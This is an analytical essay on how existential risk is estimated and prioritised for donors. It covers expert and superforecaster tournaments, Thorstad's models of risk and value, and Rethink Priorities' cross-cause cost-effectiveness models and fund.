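In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness to policymakers, and whether a small research group could apply it. No method was best on all four criteria.

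The "doomsday argument" is one of the easiest methods to use, since anyone can apply it without data, but it scored very low on the other three criteria. It assumes that we are unlikely to be living in the first few per cent of human history, and infers that the future is probably not enormously longer than the past. One version gives a less than 2.5 per cent chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20 per cent chance that it will die out within a century.

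Models based on real events can disagree even more. Two teams estimated the chance that experiments on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Differing by a factor of about 3,200 at each step is enough to produce that gap.

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for consulting experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates in rounds, as in a horizon scan. They also found that the field often cites poorly made estimates when better ones exist. That part of under-evaluation should be easy to fix, since researchers only need to read and use existing work.

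Seth Baum replied the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He reviewed the same methods and found that the easier ones generally gave worse results, so better estimates will take more work. He also argued that only some decisions require a probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. With mirror bacteria, for example, funders lost so little by refusing funding that they did not need an exact figure for the danger. A donor choosing between existential risk and malaria does need such a figure, because the choice depends on how much danger a given sum removes.

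### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to consult experts systematically ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes how 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years, made forecasts up to 2100. Participants worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams whose members tried to persuade one another. Because nobody would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting what other participants would say.

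The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, and the last three rows show those of experts on each risk.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts knew more about the subject, but they may have chosen it because they already thought the danger was high. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had better records, but on questions whose answers could be known within a few years.

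In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the forecasts whose dates had passed. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent, but an AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people who forecast the near term well did not consistently give higher or lower extinction risks than the others.

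The institute then tried a longer discussion of AI alone, between 11 people who were worried about it and 11 sceptics. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. Both estimates had changed only slightly. Waiting a few years will not settle the disagreement either. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, someone who began by thinking the 6 per cent and 1 per cent forecasts equally likely to be right would, after three years without a catastrophe, still give the 6 per cent forecast a 49.95 per cent chance of being the right one.

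### Counting only the next three generations

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, a series of reports from 2023, examined whether existential-risk work is far better than other causes, as many effective altruists believed. One report, by Laura Duffy, counted only the next 120 to 180 years. Clatterbuck's *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) explains the results.

Duffy's most important input is the number of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) by which $1 billion would lower the risk. Researchers surveyed typically estimate between 0.1 and 10 for an effective project, a hundredfold range. The old guess by 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion would buy a reduction of one percentage point, implies 1 basis point per $1 billion. Duffy then allows for projects that achieve nothing or make matters worse. In one of her scenarios, a project has a 20 per cent chance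 of having any effect, and any effect has a 55 per cent chance of being good.

A simplified calculation shows how much the possibility of harm matters. Suppose a $1 billion project with those chances lowers the risk by 10 basis points if it goes well and raises it by 5 if it goes badly. The expected reduction is 0.2 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 5) = 0.65 basis points. With 8 billion people alive, that is 520,000 lives saved in expectation, at about $1,900 each. If a bad outcome instead raises the risk by 10 basis points, the expected reduction falls to 0.2 basis points and the cost per life rises to about $6,300, close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

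Duffy's own results have the same pattern. Existential-risk projects that reduced the risk by less than 1.5 basis points per $1 billion were about as cost-effective as bed nets. Projects that reduced it by much more for the same money were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as bed nets, and only very implausible assumptions raised that to about 100 times.

Campaigns for cage-free eggs did at least as well as existential-risk work in every plausible scenario. This result uses Rethink Priorities' "welfare ranges", which estimate how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be, relative to a human's. With lower welfare ranges, existential-risk work did much better than the campaigns in only a couple of scenarios.

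### Why a high risk can make the work less valuable

Leaving out the distant future removes the main reason many people give for working on existential risk. But the philosopher David Thorstad uses a model that builds on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that including it strengthens the case for this work less than one might expect.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with three simplifying assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of extinction is the same in every century, r. And a donor can lower the risk only in the present century, by a fraction f. If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value and a chance at each later one:

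> value of surviving = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

The donor raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. The gain is therefore

> f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, halving it this century adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving, and survival is worth five centuries of value. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is half a century's value. A high risk makes protection this century more useful, but it also means that something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

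If a donor can reduce risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, the work is less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half the value of a century when the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth when it is 20 per cent. If the value of each century grows over time, the work is worth more, but its value falls faster as risk rises. With linear growth (v, 2v, 3v and so on), cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50v if the risk is 0.2 per cent a century and 0.5v if it is 20 per cent. Thorstad concludes in *High Risk, Low Reward* that people who call for more work because the risk is high may have been helping their opponents.

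The model rules out an astronomical value for reducing existential risk, but the work can still be a bargain for donors, because a century of life for 8 billion people comes to 800 billion years. If $1 billion cut this century's risk by 0.01 per cent of its level, the gain would be 80 million years of life at about $12 each, roughly a tenth of what a year of life costs with bed nets. The model also changes which disagreements matter. The gap between 1 and 6 per cent in the forecasting tournament would make no difference to the value of a given proportional cut for people who count everyone in the future, but it would change that value sixfold for people who count only those alive today.

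### If the risk falls later

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea Thorstad traces to Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has made people dangerous to themselves before they have learned to control it, but the risk will fall and stay low if they survive the next few centuries. Surviving this century would then give humanity a good chance of a very long future.

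Thorstad agrees that this could restore astronomical value. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming that the risk is 20 per cent in each dangerous century and that every century has the same value.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
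| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low, and Thorstad doubts both. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology may make the future worse. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds little detail on how this would reduce the risk enough. For example, a single world government would have only about 6 to 25 times as many people to protect as China, India or the United States does now, because China and India each contain more than a sixth of the world's people and the United States about 4 per cent.

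Space settlement would guard against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together, compared with 1 in 6 for all causes. Thorstad also considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best of the three arguments, but that it is weaker when the danger comes from technology rather than consumption. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period, which many people who worry about AI would consider the most likely way for it to end.

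The time of perils can dominate a donor's calculation even if the donor thinks it unlikely. A donor who gives a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent for ever, should value the cut at about 1.7v. The most favourable case accounts for 94 per cent of that value. Low confidence matters most here, because nobody has good evidence about whether that case's chance is 1 per cent, 30 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

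### What the simulations found

Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities extended this kind of model to several patterns of risk and growth. According to Clatterbuck, the future was worth 110 million times as much with a time of perils and cubic growth as with constant risk and constant value. An intervention's value also depended heavily on how long it keeps the risk down. A law that Congress repeals after five years was worth far less than one that lowers the risk for a century.

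In late 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model that compares projects across global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, such as a project's cost or its chance of doing harm. The model draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges and calculates what the project would achieve under each. By default it counts effects over a thousand years, but users can extend that period to include a future in which people settle other solar systems.

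With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, existential-risk projects had by far the highest expected value over the long term. But with a long future, the estimate switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of random draws. A hypothetical project with a one-in-a-million chance of doing a billion units of good and half that chance of doing a billion units of harm shows why. Its expected value is 500 units of good, but about four in five runs of 150,000 draws would include neither outcome, making the project seem worthless. In most of the other runs, it would seem either enormously good or enormously bad.

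More computing power fixes that problem, but not a mistake in the one-in-a-million figure. The results depended mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. The model also treats its inputs as unrelated. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fastest, their expected value could become massively negative.

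### Three kinds of caution

Some donors don't want to bet on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, even if the bet has a high expected value. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* models several ways of being cautious, and Clatterbuck describes three.

One form of risk aversion is to give extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world, which usually favours preventing extinction. Another is to worry about wasting one's own money or doing harm, which usually favours global health. The third is to avoid bets whose probabilities nobody knows, which also favours global health.

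The first two can come from the same mathematics. Consider a donor who squares the probability of a good outcome before multiplying, so that a 10 per cent chance counts as 1 per cent. If they apply this rule to what their own donation achieves, a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is worth 1 and a 99 per cent chance of saving 5 is worth 4.9, so they choose the safer project, although its expected value is about half as high. But if they apply it to the fate of the world, raising humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent counts as 1.6 points instead of 1 (0.81² − 0.80² = 0.0161), so their caution makes them keener to prevent extinction.

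Caution also affects the choice of project. In Duffy's models, speculative projects that might backfire quickly became worse than doing nothing, while some safer ones with long-lasting effects did as well as cage-free campaigns. For biosecurity, Clatterbuck tentatively suggests protective equipment and air filters as safer choices, because they would be useful even without an extinction-level pandemic. Searching for dangerous viruses might have a higher expected value, but the findings could help someone cause such a pandemic. She adds that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since humanity could survive for a very long time in misery.

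### Turning the model into a fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities opened a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among the three causes. It includes funds for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

The new model combines several "worldviews", each with its own position on animals, risk and the distant future. Rethink Priorities told a commenter that there were 14, and that some gave no weight to anything more than 500 years away. In the others, most of the value of preventing extinction comes from that later period.

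How the model combines these views can matter as much as the views themselves. Suppose a donor gives two views equal weight. Under the first, an existential-risk fund scores 1,000,000 and an animal fund scores 1. Under the second, they score 0 and 10. Averaging the scores sends all the money to the existential-risk fund. Nash bargaining uses the same scores but chooses the split that gives the largest product of the two views' total scores, which sends about half the money to each fund.

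Rethink Priorities gives some weight to each of several such methods, down from nine in the announcement to six in its *Methodology*. The current version replaces a single discount for later effects with two, one for effects that fade and one for doubt about whether distant effects are good or bad. It also reduces the weight of the most extreme results, such as those in the top 2.5 per cent, a threshold Rethink Priorities calls a judgment call.

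Animal welfare gets a relatively large share of the fund because, according to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the work can help very many animals cheaply and its effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. But the result depends on moral weights, which observation cannot provide. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the lowest non-zero setting in the fund's public quiz gives a shrimp 0.1 per cent of a human's capacity for welfare, while a comparison based on the number of neurons would give it a thousandth of that. The fund's advanced mode allows other values. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the split among the three catastrophic risks than in the fund's other splits, because it depends on how much each risk contributes to the total danger.

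### Too few evaluations, or a question they cannot settle

In one sense there are plainly too few evaluations. Rethink Priorities calculates that only 2 per cent of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing individual projects across causes. It is asking for money for this kind of work, but the shortage seems real. When Rethink Priorities (2026) announced the fund, a commenter objected that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, disputed this but wished other groups were building such models so that people could compare them. The organisation has also received grants from four of the bodies whose funds it supports. It discloses this and makes its own estimates, but a second model from an unconnected group would be a useful check.

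Such a model, if it cost $1 million and guided $200 million of spending, would pay for itself by improving that spending by 0.5 per cent. That seems within reach when the causes may differ by a factor of ten or more. Rethink Priorities claims that a 0.001 per cent improvement in spending hundreds of millions of dollars could justify $1 million of modelling, but 0.001 per cent of $200 million is only $2,000.

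Other groups could also improve some of the inputs by studying how long past safety laws and treaties lasted, how often protective programmes caused harm, and what earlier grants changed. They could publish the sensitivity analysis that Rethink Priorities is still preparing, which would show donors which assumptions change the ranking. This research could distinguish good existential-risk projects from bad ones, and might show that some are better than bed nets even if donors ignore the distant future.

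It could not show whether the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent a century and stay there, or how much a shrimp matters morally. The claim that existential-risk work is astronomically better than everything else depends on the first question, and its comparison with animal welfare depends partly on the second. Calling that claim "under-evaluated" is misleading, because it suggests that a few more competent studies would supply the answer. The term is much better suited to individual projects, which are what donors fund.
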